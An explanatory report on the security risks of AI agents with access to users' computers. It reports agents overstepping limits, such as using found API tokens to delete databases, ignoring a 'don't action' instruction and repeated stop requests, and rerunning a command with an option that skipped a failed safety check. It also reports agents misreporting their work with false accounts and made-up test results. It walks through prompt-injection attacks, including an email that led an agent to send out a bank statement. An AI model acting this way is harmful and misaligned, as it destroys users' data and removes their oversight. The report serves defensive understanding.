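# Security risks when people without security training give AI agents access to their computers

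## What an AI agent with system access is

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to choose and carry out a series of actions to complete a user's task. A language model on its own only produces text. With tools, it can also read and edit files, run commands, search the web and use outside services, according to Anthropic's guide to its programming agent Claude Code. An agent has system access when those tools work on the user's own computer, among the user's files and accounts.

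Such agents began as aids for programmers, who are still their main users. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls coding agents the dominant category and puts the users of products such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex in the millions. Programmers soon used Claude Code for almost everything besides code, so Anthropic built a second product, which its announcement, *Cowork* (2026), describes as a simpler way for "anyone—not just developers" to work with an agent. The person who grants an agent access often also has to judge whether a given action is safe, and many of the people now granting access have no way to tell.

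### One request, step by step

Take the request "tidy my downloads folder". Sorting and renaming downloads is the first example that Anthropic's announcement gives of what Cowork can do.

The model that handles the request usually runs on a distant server. The harness, the program that carries out the model's actions and enforces permission settings, runs on the user's computer. Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw are all harnesses. *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, an account by OpenAI engineer Wiesen, describes Codex as managing a conversation between a person at a keyboard and a model in the cloud. The model doesn't access files directly but writes requests for actions, which the harness carries out or refuses.

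The harness sends the model the user's words and a description of every available tool. The model replies with a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format for the harness to perform one action, in this case listing the contents of the Downloads folder. The harness checks the call against its rules. Listing a folder changes nothing, and Claude Code runs a built-in set of such read-only commands without asking the user for permission, according to Anthropic. The computer produces the list, and the harness passes it back to the model, which now has perhaps four hundred file names and no other information about the files.

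Next the model proposes to create folders for invoices, photographs and installers, and to move files into them. Those actions change the disk, so a harness set to ask for approval will stop and show the user the proposed changes. If the user agrees, the command runs and the model receives the outcome, including any error message. A name like "scan0041.pdf" says little about what the file contains, so the model may request to open it. The file's text then also goes to the model, and leaves the computer if the model runs in the cloud.

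This cycle of proposing, checking, running and returning the result is called the agent loop. Zhong and colleagues note that one session can go through hundreds of rounds. The loop ends when the model responds with text instead of another tool call, typically a summary of the work. The model generates this summary the same way it generates its other text, and the summary can be wrong about what happened on the disk.

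The user did not say whether tidying includes deleting. If the agent deletes old installers and some files that look like duplicates, but the user only wanted things sorted, that is overreach, which means the agent acts on its own initiative beyond what the user asked for. Anthropic calls this overeager behaviour. In its announcement, Anthropic warns that Cowork can delete local files if instructed to and may misinterpret an instruction, so users should give very clear guidance.

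An instruction such as "Don't delete anything" helps because it influences what the model proposes, but it does not change what the harness permits. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces the permission rules, and the model does not. An instruction can also be lost during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and when the session fills that space, Claude Code replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the conversation.

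### Why the shell matters

A harness gives the model two routes to the user's files. The first is a set of built-in tools that each do one fixed thing, such as reading a file or replacing some text in it. The harness's own code carries out these actions, so it can check which file is involved and block the action on that basis. The second route is the shell, the text interface through which a program can run almost any command the user could run. As Anthropic puts it, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." The model supplies a line of text, and the computer executes it.

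Agents rely on the shell because their built-in tools cover few operations. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison of six harnesses, the tools listed for Claude Code can read, write, edit, search and list files, but not move or delete them. An agent therefore needs shell commands even to tidy a folder, and also to unpack an archive or install a program.

The harness has less precise control over shell commands because it can inspect a command's wording, but the wording does not reliably reveal the effect. Several different commands can delete a file, and a short, ordinary-looking command can start a script that does much more. A rule that stops the built-in reading tool from opening a private file does not stop a shell command that prints the same file. Small mistakes can also do more damage in a shell than elsewhere. The tilde character (~) is shorthand for the user's whole home folder. In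 one case that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent trying to delete a file named "~" deleted the home folder because its command did not mark the tilde as an ordinary character.

Some agents operate a computer through its screen, as a person would. *A Systematization of Security Vulnerabilities in Computer Use Agents* (Jones, Severi and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop much like the one above, except that the model receives a screenshot or a description of the page and responds by clicking or typing. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, compares clicks with shell commands. Clicks must be precise, and a short delay can make one land on the wrong thing. A shell command combines many steps and usually has more direct power over files, networks and running programs, so a mistake can do more damage. But a single click can also confirm a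 destructive operation, so the survey does not conclude that clicking is safe.

### What the user's own rights cover

A program normally runs with the rights of the person who started it, and agents are no exception. Codex by default has a real user's permissions and "can do everything the user can do", in the words of Wiesen, before any restriction comes into play. On a home or office computer, those rights take in more than people tend to have in mind when they think about a downloads folder:

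- Documents, photographs and stored mail, including folders that synchronise with an online service and any backup drive that happens to be plugged in.
- Saved passwords and keys. A browser keeps logins in a profile folder on the disk. Programmers' machines often also hold SSH keys, which are files that open a connection to other computers, and credentials for rented cloud servers. Anthropic names all of these as sensitive in its documentation, together with the history of past shell commands.
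- Logged-in accounts. After a login, a website leaves a small file called a cookie in the browser, and the cookie stands in for the password from then on. An agent working in that browser can act in the account without logging in again, and Jones and colleagues include payments and account settings in its reach. They add that the systems on the receiving end cannot reliably tell the agent's actions from the user's.
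- Start-up settings, meaning the files that the computer runs through whenever the user logs in or opens a shell. One added line in such a file will run again and again, long after the agent has finished. Claude Code keeps a list of these files and applies separate rules to changes in them.

The user's rights normally do not extend to other people's accounts or the core of the operating system, which require an administrator's password. This limit is only modestly reassuring, because the owner can reinstall Windows but cannot replace the only copy of a thesis.

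Some products narrow these rights from the start. A Cowork user chooses which folders the agent may use, and Anthropic states that the agent cannot read or edit anything else. According to Wiesen, Codex can by default read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the folder where it is working and has no internet access unless the user asks for it.

### The basic controls

A permission prompt lets the user allow or deny one proposed action before it runs. In Claude Code, it shows a short description, the command and a few possible answers, including "yes, and don't ask again" for commands of the same form. Choosing that answer creates an allow rule, a saved setting that lets a class of actions run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, an allow rule for a shell command also applies in later sessions on the same project, so the user can approve commands that haven't been proposed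 yet with one answer.

Long tasks can produce many permission prompts, which can lead to approval fatigue, where users pay less attention to prompts as their number grows. Users can also turn on bypass mode, also called YOLO mode, in which the agent acts without prompting them. Claude Code's version still prompts for a few actions, such as a command that it recognises as deleting the entire home folder. Anthropic tells users to use the mode only in isolated environments where the agent cannot damage the host computer.

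A sandbox is a restricted environment, enforced by the operating system, that limits which files, programs and network addresses an agent can reach. According to Wiesen, the system starts a command with reduced permissions, and every program that the command starts inherits the same limits. This makes a sandbox much less sensitive to wording than a rule about commands, because a forbidden deletion fails however the model words the command. OpenAI's *Sandbox*, a help page for Codex, distinguishes the sandbox, which sets the boundary, from the approval policy, which determines when the agent must stop and ask before crossing it. Codex's bypass mode, called full access, switches off both. A sandbox does not protect what is inside the boundary, so an agent confined to the downloads folder can still empty it.

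Anthropic has also moved much of the judging from the user to a model. In auto mode, a model decides whether a proposed action may run. Anthropic now makes this the usual starting mode for Claude Code sessions in a terminal, the window in which people type shell commands. The false negative rate of a reviewer, human or model, is the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer lets through. For example, a reviewer who approves three out of ten dangerous actions has a false negative rate of 30 per cent.

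### Add-ons and hostile text

Users can extend an agent beyond the tools that come with it. A skill is a set of instructions, often with code, that gives an agent a new ability, such as producing slides in a particular format. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives the model a short description of each skill at the start of a session and loads the rest when the skill is used. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect tools to agents. Someone who connects a mail account through MCP may add "search messages" and "send message" to the tools the model can call, and the agent can then act beyond the computer by sending mail to other people.

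An attacker can redirect an agent by hiding instructions in content it reads, which is called prompt injection. For example, a PDF in the downloads folder could contain a sentence written for agents rather than people. This works because the agent loop returns web pages, file contents and tool results to the model as text to work from. Chen and colleagues point out that the same stream may carry the user's intent, harmless content, deceptive prompts and output that an attacker controls. An agent can also overreach without an attacker being involved.

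### Two kinds of non-specialist

"Non-specialist" covers two kinds of user. One is the office worker or home user with no software background. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic designed Cowork for non-technical users rather than programmers, and Anthropic says on its page that "No technical background is required." Some of these users also use programmers' tools. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Code*, mentions product managers, founders and operations teams who build working tools by describing the result in plain language. These users may not understand a shell command in a permission prompt.

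The other is the programmer without security training, who can read the command but may not realise that installing a code package can run a stranger's script, or that the script can copy an SSH key and send it to another computer.

Most existing evidence concerns programmers. Zhong and colleagues gathered 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Of these, 205 came from GitHub, where programmers share code and report faults, and 255 involved five programming tools (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor, Gemini and Copilot). The study classifies what happened to the files and why, but not how much the user knew about security, so it cannot separate trained programmers from untrained ones. It also cannot show how often home users come to harm, because someone who loses family photographs is unlikely to file a report on GitHub.

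Programmers' experience with agents applies only partly to other users. The agent loop and the shell work the same way for everyone, but a person who cannot read a command will presumably judge it less well than a programmer would. Programmers also often keep their work in git, a system that stores earlier versions of files, while few people use it for documents such as tax papers. These differences raise the risk for office workers, but Cowork's restriction to chosen folders lowers it. A rate of harm measured among programmers could therefore be too low or too high for office workers.

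## How an agent damages or exposes its user's computer

An agent can do damage while carrying out its user's request, or because an outsider has gained influence over what it does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action:

- Overeager behaviour, or overreach. The agent might, for example, use a password it happened to find.
- Honest mistakes. The agent misjudges what a command affects, for example by treating a shared resource as a private test copy.
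- Prompt injection. The hostile text may sit in a file, a web page or a tool result.
- A misaligned model, meaning one that pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this in practice, though it tests each model it releases for it.

The list of four causes explains why an agent would choose a dangerous action. It leaves out cases where the agent's action is ordinary and the danger comes from something else, such as a malicious script inside a code package or a harness that loses the user's instructions. A user who relied on the list alone would miss some of the worst cases. Anthropic does address hostile code in part, because auto mode's rules block some uses of code from outside sources.

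### Overreach

On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a private area for testing code, when it had a problem with its login details. It searched through unrelated files and found an API token, a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password. It used the token to delete the database and its backups with a single command.

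The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that PocketOS had not realised the token allowed this, and that the company eventually got the data back. The Verge also warns that some of the details come from the chatbot's own account of its actions, which is weak evidence.

In a very similar case from Anthropic's internal incident log, an agent met a login error partway through a task and began searching settings files for other tokens without asking anyone. In other entries, one agent uploaded an engineer's GitHub login token to an internal computing cluster, another tried to alter a live database, and a third repeated a command after a safety check failed, using an option that skipped the check.

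When a login fails, an agent may search for another and use it without authority. Anthropic says this behaviour is hard to catch because it looks like reasonable problem-solving. Programmers often search for a working login in the same situation. The computer accepts whatever valid token the agent finds, because such a token works for anyone who presents it. A home computer with saved browser logins gives an agent much the same opportunity.

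### Mistakes about what a command affects

Nick Davidov, a venture capitalist, asked the agent Cowork to organise his wife's desktop, and it deleted her photographs. According to a screenshot quoted by Futurism, the agent's script ran a deletion command on her existing photo folder instead of a separate, empty one. NDTV's *I Nearly Had A Heart Attack* puts the loss at more than 15,000 photographs from 15 years. The command bypassed the Trash, and standard recovery tools failed. Apple's support staff then helped Davidov restore the files through iCloud Drive, Apple's online storage.

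Restricting Cowork to chosen folders presumably made no difference, because the photographs were in the place he had asked it to organise. A copy elsewhere saved him from losing them permanently.

A report in the AI Incident Database describes an accident involving Antigravity, a Google programming tool, and a Greek photographer named as Tassos. It quotes the agent's explanation that a command meant to clear a project's cache, its store of temporary files, had targeted his whole D: drive. The command ran without his approval because he was using Turbo mode, Antigravity's version of bypass mode. He accepted some of the blame but argued that responsibility "is shared" when a tool can issue such a command.

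The OECD's *Google Antigravity AI Deletes User's Entire Hard Drive* (2025) describes the user as a non-developer and the loss as irreversible. The AI-written summary also claims that the tool bypassed safeguards, but doesn't mention Turbo mode. The case is still unusually relevant here because most published accounts of agent accidents come from programmers.

Overreach and honest mistakes can be hard to tell apart. Anthropic counts the deletion of an engineer's remote branches (lines of work stored on a shared server) as overeager, but also says the agent misinterpreted the instruction. The distinction matters most to whoever has to stop the action, because a reviewer can often catch overreach by comparing the action with the request, while catching a mistake requires knowing what is on the disk. For example, a command to remove a folder that the agent wrongly describes as empty looks harmless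 to a reviewer who hasn't checked the folder.

### An instruction to confirm first

In February 2026, Summer Yue gave OpenClaw access to her email. Yue is a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, where she works on making AI systems do what people intend. She described what happened in posts that the programmer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced on his blog on 23 February.

Yue had asked the agent to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting anyway. The screenshot she posted shows that she asked what it was doing at 6:00 pm, then told it to stop three times over the next three minutes. The agent kept issuing commands to clear out old mail, including one to bin everything from before 15 February that was not on a list of messages to keep. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini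 that hosted OpenClaw. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she had to shut down the processes there by hand.

According to Yue, her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, the automatic summarising of a long session, and her instruction got lost in the process. Emails take up space in the model's limited input, so a bigger inbox makes compaction more likely. This also explains why her earlier trial gave her no warning, since the test inbox was too small to produce the fault. The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that she had used the same arrangement on that inbox for weeks, and that it had worked well enough to gain her trust.

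None of Anthropic's four causes describes this very well. If Yue is right, the harness removed the task's most important condition, and the agent carried on without it.

It is tempting to conclude that the instruction only needed to be stored somewhere safer. Afterwards the agent promised to save it as a permanent rule in a file called MEMORY.md, whose contents survive compaction. That would deal with forgetting, but a model can also disregard an instruction that is right in front of it. Zhong and colleagues, in their study of 290 public reports, found 56 in which the model did not follow the user's instructions. In 28 of them the instruction had dropped out during compaction. In 38 the model ignored it, sometimes after acknowledging it. (Some reports involved both.)

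An enforced limit works outside the model, whereas Yue's instruction left OpenClaw able to delete her mail. If she had given it a login that could read mail but not delete it, the mail service would have refused every deletion, regardless of what remained in the conversation. If the harness had required a click before each deletion, the agent would have had to wait.

Users without security training may also not know how to stop an agent. Tom's Hardware reports that commenters told Yue that OpenClaw's code has a built-in command for a message that says only "stop". The messages she sent while her email was disappearing contained other words too, so the model may have received them as conversation instead of the harness receiving them as a command. Few people would guess that this difference matters, especially in the middle of such an incident.

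Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Kate Crawford, a research professor at the University of Southern California, argued that if someone in Yue's position has such problems, everyone should ask how well these systems have been tested before people delegate to them (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*). Both points seem fair, since a more cautious set-up would have protected the inbox, and Yue knew far more about AI than most people who will connect an agent to theirs.

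### From an email to a leaked file

Unlike the accidental harm in the cases so far, prompt injection involves an attacker, who may need only the user's email address.

A journalist tried this on himself for Android Authority's *I hacked my own computer using OpenClaw and it was terrifyingly easy* (2026), published on 3 February. He installed OpenClaw on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer, and gave it a throwaway Gmail account and some fake documents. The model was a version of Qwen3 small enough to run on his gaming PC. He scheduled the agent to check for unread mail every five minutes and summarise what it found, which is about as innocent a job as one could give it. The attack then went like this:

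1. The journalist emailed the account from an address that the agent did not know, and asked for bank details.
2. At its next check, the agent opened the email. Its text went to the model along with the instruction to summarise it.
3. The model took up the request in the email as a task of its own. The journalist could see this happen in the logs.
4. The agent listed the contents of the Documents folder and picked out a fake bank statement from among several files.
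5. It attached the statement to a reply and sent it to the stranger.

The attack took about a minute. The journalist's email did not name a file, supply a command or explain how to send an attachment. The agent worked out these details itself, so the attacker needed no technical skill. In two more tests by email, the agent deleted the entire Documents folder, then downloaded and ran a script from the internet. The script only filled the computer with junk folders, but a malicious one could have given an attacker lasting remote access.

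OpenAI's GPT-4o mini sent out the bank details and ran commands as readily as Qwen3, but other models did better. GPT-5 nano asked for confirmation before finishing each task, which stopped the attack because the attacker could not answer by email. It still read the financial documents, so their contents went to OpenAI even though the attacker got nothing. Two of Google's Gemini Flash models would not delete files or run scripts without confirmation, but both looked for the financial documents and reached a usage limit before it became clear whether they would send them.

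This was one person's test of a few small models, so it cannot show how often such an attack would succeed against a larger one. But the journalist chose small models partly because they cost less, which matters for a job that runs every five minutes. The assistant also ran unsupervised, which is much of the appeal of scheduling one.

### The three conditions for data theft

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, describes three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

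- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image that an attacker could have written or altered
- a way to send information out

The journalist's agent met all three conditions. It could read his documents, anyone could write to its inbox, and it could send email. If any one of these had been missing, the agent would not have leaked the bank statement.

Willison says the problem arises because the model receives everything as a single stream of text and cannot reliably judge an instruction by where it came from. Ordinary software separates the program more clearly from the data it processes. Telling the model to ignore instructions in emails may help, but an attacker can phrase a request in endless ways and needs only one to work.

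People tend to underestimate the last condition. An agent that cannot send email can still leak stolen information by putting it in the web address of an image it loads or a link the user clicks. Willison describes an attack on Antigravity in which PromptArmor, a security company, planted instructions in tiny type on a web page that posed as a technical guide. The agent collected credentials and code from the user's project, then sent them out by opening a malicious site in a browser.

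Companies have usually responded to such discoveries by blocking the route the researchers used to send data out. That works for a product whose tools all come from one company. A user who connects tools from several makers through MCP creates a combination that perhaps none of the makers has examined. A single tool can even meet all three conditions. Willison gives the example of a GitHub connector that could read messages from strangers, open private projects and publish changes.

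He advises users to avoid the combination entirely. He has little faith in products that promise to catch 95 per cent of attacks, because he considers that a failing grade in web security. The advice is sound, but an assistant that reads and replies to incoming mail needs all three abilities, so following it means giving up the assistant, or at least having a person send the replies.

The three conditions apply only to theft. To delete the Documents folder, the journalist's agent only had to read hostile text and have permission to delete files. It didn't need a way to send data out. Blocking an agent's outgoing traffic therefore protects the user's secrets from this kind of theft but doesn't make files any harder to delete.

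### Malicious code in ordinary software

Prompt injection works by changing the agent's behavior, but malicious code can cause harm even when the agent does exactly what the user wants. The computer runs a malicious program just as it runs any other.

Zhong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to build a project, which means turning source code into a program that can run. Most projects depend on packages that other people wrote, and a package can contain a script that runs during the build. A malicious script could read the user's SSH key and add a line to the shell's start-up settings. A permission prompt would show the user only the normal build command. The agent might not notice what the script did either, since it generally learns about a command's effects from the text that the command prints.

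In early 2026 a similar attack reached thousands of computers through Cline, another programming agent. According to Krebs on Security (2026), which draws on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai, Cline's makers had set up an agent to sort problem reports on GitHub, where anyone could file one. On 28 January an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into an official Cline update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full access to the system, on the computers of people who had not asked for it.

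The prompt injection took place at Cline's end, and users received its result as a normal software update, without having to open a suspicious email or approve a strange command. Reading the usual warnings about prompt injection would not have made them safer. Skills can spread malicious code in a similar way. Jamieson O'Reilly, who tests companies' security by breaking into their systems, demonstrated this with OpenClaw's public collection of skills.

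O'Reilly also found a weakness in the harness and its settings that required no malicious code and no mistake by a model. A quick search turned up hundreds of OpenClaw control pages that people had left open to the internet. According to Krebs on Security, an outsider could use a badly configured page to read every credential the agent held, along with months of private messages. The outsider could also alter messages before the owner saw them.

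### What 290 public reports contain

Individual cases show what can go wrong but give little idea of what usually does. The collection by Zhong and colleagues is the broadest attempt to find out. Besides the 205 reports from GitHub, it includes 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blogs and 11 from the National Vulnerability Database, a United States catalogue of security flaws. They removed duplicates and cases where the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. They labelled 100 reports by hand to develop their categories, then had an agent label all 290 and checked and corrected its output.

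The reports include 158 incidents, in which someone suffered confirmed harm; 49 exploits, in which someone demonstrated a working attack; and 83 weaknesses, which are flaws that nobody had shown to cause harm. The figures on damage come from the 207 incidents and exploits, and leave out reports that lacked the relevant detail.

Overwriting was the most common kind of damage, at 44 per cent, followed by deletion at 39 per cent and leaked secrets at 17 per cent. Much of the press coverage, however, is about deletion. An overwritten file stays in its folder under the same name, but an agent may have emptied it or replaced its contents with invented data, so someone who looks only at the folder might not notice the damage.

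In 42 per cent of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. It affected system files in 15 per cent, the user's other files in 14 per cent and secrets in 13 per cent. Where the outcome was known, the damage was unrecoverable in 40 per cent of cases, with all the data lost in 23 per cent and some of it in 17 per cent. Users could easily undo the damage in 31 per cent, and recovery in the other 29 per cent took real effort, such as restoring a backup.

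The agent usually did not warn the user. In 68 per cent of the reports that recorded its reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11 per cent it gave a false account, such as made-up test results. In the remaining 21 per cent, it recognised the harm and apologised. Most users (83 per cent) noticed the harm straight away, but some found out only later, and in 8 per cent of cases the affected person never knew. Those last cases came from security researchers and typically involved silent theft of credentials.

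Zhong and colleagues found the model at fault in 168 of the 290 reports, the harness in 218 and the user's review of actions in 105. The numbers overlap because an accident often has several causes. For example, a model may propose a bad deletion, a filter may fail to recognise it, and the user may have turned off approval prompts.

| Where the cause lay | What went wrong | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
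| Model | Wrong action | 130 | Asked to delete only the files it had created, an agent deleted all the project's code |
| Model | Instruction not followed | 56 | An instruction disappeared when the harness shortened the conversation |
| Model | Prompt injection | 21 | Text on a web page led an agent to leak secrets |
| Harness | Failed safeguard | 147 | The file-reading tool refused to open a file, so the agent read it through the shell |
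| Harness | Settings too loose or too strict | 130 | A user turned off delete protection to clear duplicates, and the agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project |
| User review | Actions approved automatically | 80 | A user turned on bypass mode to avoid constant prompts |
| User review | Prompt gave too little information | 31 | A routine-looking command ran whatever code was in a script |

Wrong actions by the model appear about six times as often as prompt injection. This suggests that ordinary errors are a greater risk to users than attackers are, at least among accidents that people notice and report. The ratio deserves little weight, however, because people are more likely to notice and report a deleted folder than a well-executed theft that leaves no sign.

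The large number for harnesses needs similar caution. People use GitHub to report faults in programs, and many of the 83 weaknesses are ways around safeguards. A collection from such sources will contain many harness faults even if they cause a smaller share of actual losses.

Zhong and colleagues cannot calculate a rate of harm from these figures, because they do not know how many sessions people ran in total or how many accidents went unreported. People who quickly recover a lost file have little reason to tell anyone, so the 40 per cent figure does not mean that an agent's mistake has a 40 per cent chance of being permanent.

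Reports of this kind have continued since the collection ended in March 2026. In a post titled *CRITICAL BUG* on Google's AI forum, a user describes losing the entire C: drive of a Windows laptop to Antigravity on 21 July while automating downloads of scientific papers and processing maps. The account is detailed and angry, but nobody appears to have verified it independently. It may well be accurate, but even thousands of such posts would not show how many sessions were safe.

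### Harmful results from harmless requests

An experiment can measure how often an agent causes harm, which a collection of complaints cannot, because the experimenter knows how many tasks the agent attempted. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called OS-Blind, in which every request is harmless and the danger appears only as the agent does the work. The user might ask the agent to forward a document that happens to contain passwords, or to follow a link that leads to a fake login page.

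Two experts wrote OS-Blind's 300 tasks by hand. In 159 of them, the agent's surroundings already contain a threat, such as a scam email or a deceptive pop-up. In the other 141, the agent causes the harm itself by carrying out the request. The agents worked on a Linux desktop inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps damage away from the real one. They saw the screen through screenshots and responded by clicking and typing. Opening a fake login page did not count as harm, but entering personal details did. Ding and colleagues used a language model to judge most of the outcomes. They compared its verdicts with those of human experts for two systems and found close agreement.

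The tests covered six openly available models from the EvoCUA, OpenCUA and UI-TARS families, plus Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Claude 4.5 Opus. The attack success rate, the share of tasks in which the agent did something harmful, exceeded 90 per cent for all six open models. None of them explicitly refused any task. The rate was 73 per cent for Sonnet and 48 per cent for Opus.

Each agent attempted every task three times, and a task counted towards these figures if any attempt caused harm. An agent with a one-in-three chance of causing harm on each independent attempt would therefore score about 70 per cent. Opus caused harm on all three attempts in 89 tasks, or 30 per cent, which is a better guide to how often it failed consistently.

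Some of the tasks involve harassment, misinformation or forged documents rather than damage to computers. Only 84 of the 300 fall into the categories of leaked data, malware, sabotage and malicious code. Opus's rates in those four categories ranged from 21 per cent for sabotage to 69 per cent for malicious code. Because Ding and colleagues put a trap in every task, the results don't measure how often a user would meet one on a normal day.

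The malicious-code tasks are the most worrying for users who hope the agent will notice threats they can't. The agent had to set up a software project that included a harmful script. In every attempt, both Claude models followed the directions in the project's introductory file and ran the script without looking inside it. When a script arrived alone as an email attachment, Opus opened the file first and identified it as malicious. It did not make the same check when the script came in a tidy project with well-written instructions, which an attacker can easily produce.

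When the Claude models refused a task, they nearly always did so at the first step. Once they had started, they rarely stopped, even when something dangerous appeared on the screen. Splitting a job between several models made the problem worse. Sonnet's rate rose from 73 to 93 per cent when GPT-5 planned the work and handed it over in small pieces. An instruction such as "Type the username" looks harmless to a model that hasn't seen the reason for it.

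Ding and colleagues also tested a written instruction telling the models to identify and refuse harmful actions. On 50 tasks that Opus had failed every time, the instruction cut its failure rate from 100 to 50 per cent and Sonnet's from 98 to 84 per cent. One of the open models did not improve.

*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a system called AutoElicit. The system starts with a harmless request and repeatedly rewrites it, based on how an agent responds, until the agent causes harm. The wording stays realistic and innocent throughout. AutoElicit found hundreds of harmful behaviours in Claude 4.5 Haiku, Claude 4.5 Opus and OpenAI's Operator. Some of the rewritten requests also led to harmful behaviour in other leading agents.

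AutoElicit deliberately searches for failures, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are. Both studies also tested Claude models from the 4.5 generation. Anthropic has since released newer models that may do better on these tasks, but the PocketOS agent was running one of those newer models.

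## How agents reach untrained users, and the settings they come with

A company that runs a program with access to its mail, files and accounts usually makes somebody responsible for it. That person decides who may connect, installs updates, reads the logs and replaces passwords after a break-in. Anyone who installs an agent at home takes on the same job, because the agent has similar access and nobody else manages it.

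*Security*, OpenClaw's guide to running its agent safely, includes a lengthy procedure for incidents. The user first stops the program, cuts off outside connections and blocks messages from strangers. They then replace the token that protects the agent, the copies of it on every machine that connects, and the keys to outside services such as WhatsApp or the model provider. After that, they read the logs and session transcripts and check for recent settings changes that may have widened access. The instructions are sensible, but following them requires knowing what a token is and where to find a log file.

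The Cline update described above installed OpenClaw on the computers of people who hadn't asked for it. They were left to manage a powerful program that they had no reason to know was there.

Rapid development makes it harder to set up an agent safely. Between January and August 2026, OpenClaw changed what happens when the agent tries to run a command, started blocking suspicious plugins and then stopped, and introduced a new permissions system. Someone who followed a friend's careful instructions from January could have had quite a different level of protection by the summer.

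### From Clawdbot to OpenClaw 2.0

OpenClaw is an AI agent that appeared in late 2025. People run it on their own computer or a rented server and give it tasks through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. Its central part is the gateway, a program that runs continuously, receives the messages, passes them to the model and enforces the settings. According to OpenClaw, the agent can run any shell command, read and write files, use network services and, if the user connects a messaging account, send messages to anyone.

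In January 2026, OpenClaw, then called Clawdbot, told users that running an agent with shell access was "spicy" and that "There is no 'perfectly secure' setup." OpenClaw kept the second statement in the guide it published in May, where it described the program as both a product and an experiment. In the guide, OpenClaw also advised users to start with the smallest access that works and to widen it as they gain confidence.

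This advice is honest and better than what most software makers give, but it only helps people who find the security guide. A new installation starts with far more access than it needs to work.

The project has since become easier to install. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register from 31 August, reports that version 2.0's new installer puts off the complicated configuration so that people can start talking to an agent sooner, and that the rebuilt browser app resembles ChatGPT. The difficult configuration presumably used to stop some people with no technical background from using the project. They can now start on the default settings, and may never return to the configuration they skipped.

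### Commands that run without asking

In January, OpenClaw was fairly strict about shell commands. According to OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* (2026), dated 20 January, a command could run on the real computer only if the general policy and a list of permitted commands both allowed it and, where the settings required it, the user approved. If a command needed a prompt but the app that shows prompts was unavailable, OpenClaw refused the command by default.

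By April, OpenClaw's default had reversed to what this report calls bypass mode. A later edition of the same guide, OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, describes running without approval as "now the default host behavior" and lists the three settings that produce it. The first allows every command, the second turns off prompts, and the third now lets a command run when nobody can answer a prompt.

OpenClaw calls this a deliberate choice about user experience rather than a vulnerability. Its reasoning depends on its "personal assistant model", in which each gateway serves one trusted person. If the only person giving orders owns the computer, asking them to confirm each order may seem pointless.

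This reasoning is weak because the model chooses which commands to run when it carries out the owner's order. Davidov trusted himself, but the agent still deleted his wife's photographs. OpenClaw's guide tells users to assume that an attacker can manipulate the model and to limit the damage that would follow. It says that written instructions are only soft guidance against prompt injection, and that enforcement comes from tool restrictions, command approval, sandboxing and lists of permitted contacts. Command approval and sandboxing are off by default.

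The sandbox is quite restrictive once someone turns it on. By default, it gives the agent a separate working area and blocks access to the agent's normal one. If the user tries to share extra folders with the sandbox, OpenClaw blocks several that commonly hold credentials, including the one for SSH keys. However, the sandbox usually runs on Docker, a separate program for isolating software, and a home user is unlikely to have heard of it.

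A user can also believe that a protection is active when it isn't. OpenClaw's command for auditing an installation checks for two such cases. In one, the user fills in the sandbox's detailed settings but leaves the sandbox off. In the other, the user adds forbidden commands to a block list for connected devices, not knowing that the list matches only OpenClaw's internal command names and ignores the text of a shell command. Neither user would see any sign of a problem in normal use.

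The audit can repair some settings automatically. It stops open group chats from letting anyone give the agent orders, turns the hiding of secrets in logs back on and tightens file permissions. It doesn't change the sandbox or approval settings. It warns when commands can run without approval, but OpenClaw describes this warning as broad and not proof of a fault, because the project chose to allow this by default.

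The guide also offers configurations to copy, two of which are easy to confuse. The "hardened baseline" keeps the gateway private and refuses all shell commands. The "secure baseline" also keeps the gateway private but has no setting for shell commands, so the agent still runs them without asking. Below it, the guide recommends adding a sandbox for safer tool use. Someone who copies only the configuration keeps strangers away from the agent but has no added protection against the agent's own mistakes.

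The OpenClaw project seems uneasy about its default of running commands without prompts. Its blog post *Safer Than YOLO* calls this "too blunt as the only good answer for everyday use" and introduces an alternative in which a model reviews commands the user hasn't already permitted. But the post also says the default will stay for now, because the project wants to protect people without taking choices away from them. To get the safer mode on their own computer, users have to type two configuration commands, and those who most need it are probably the least likely to read the post.

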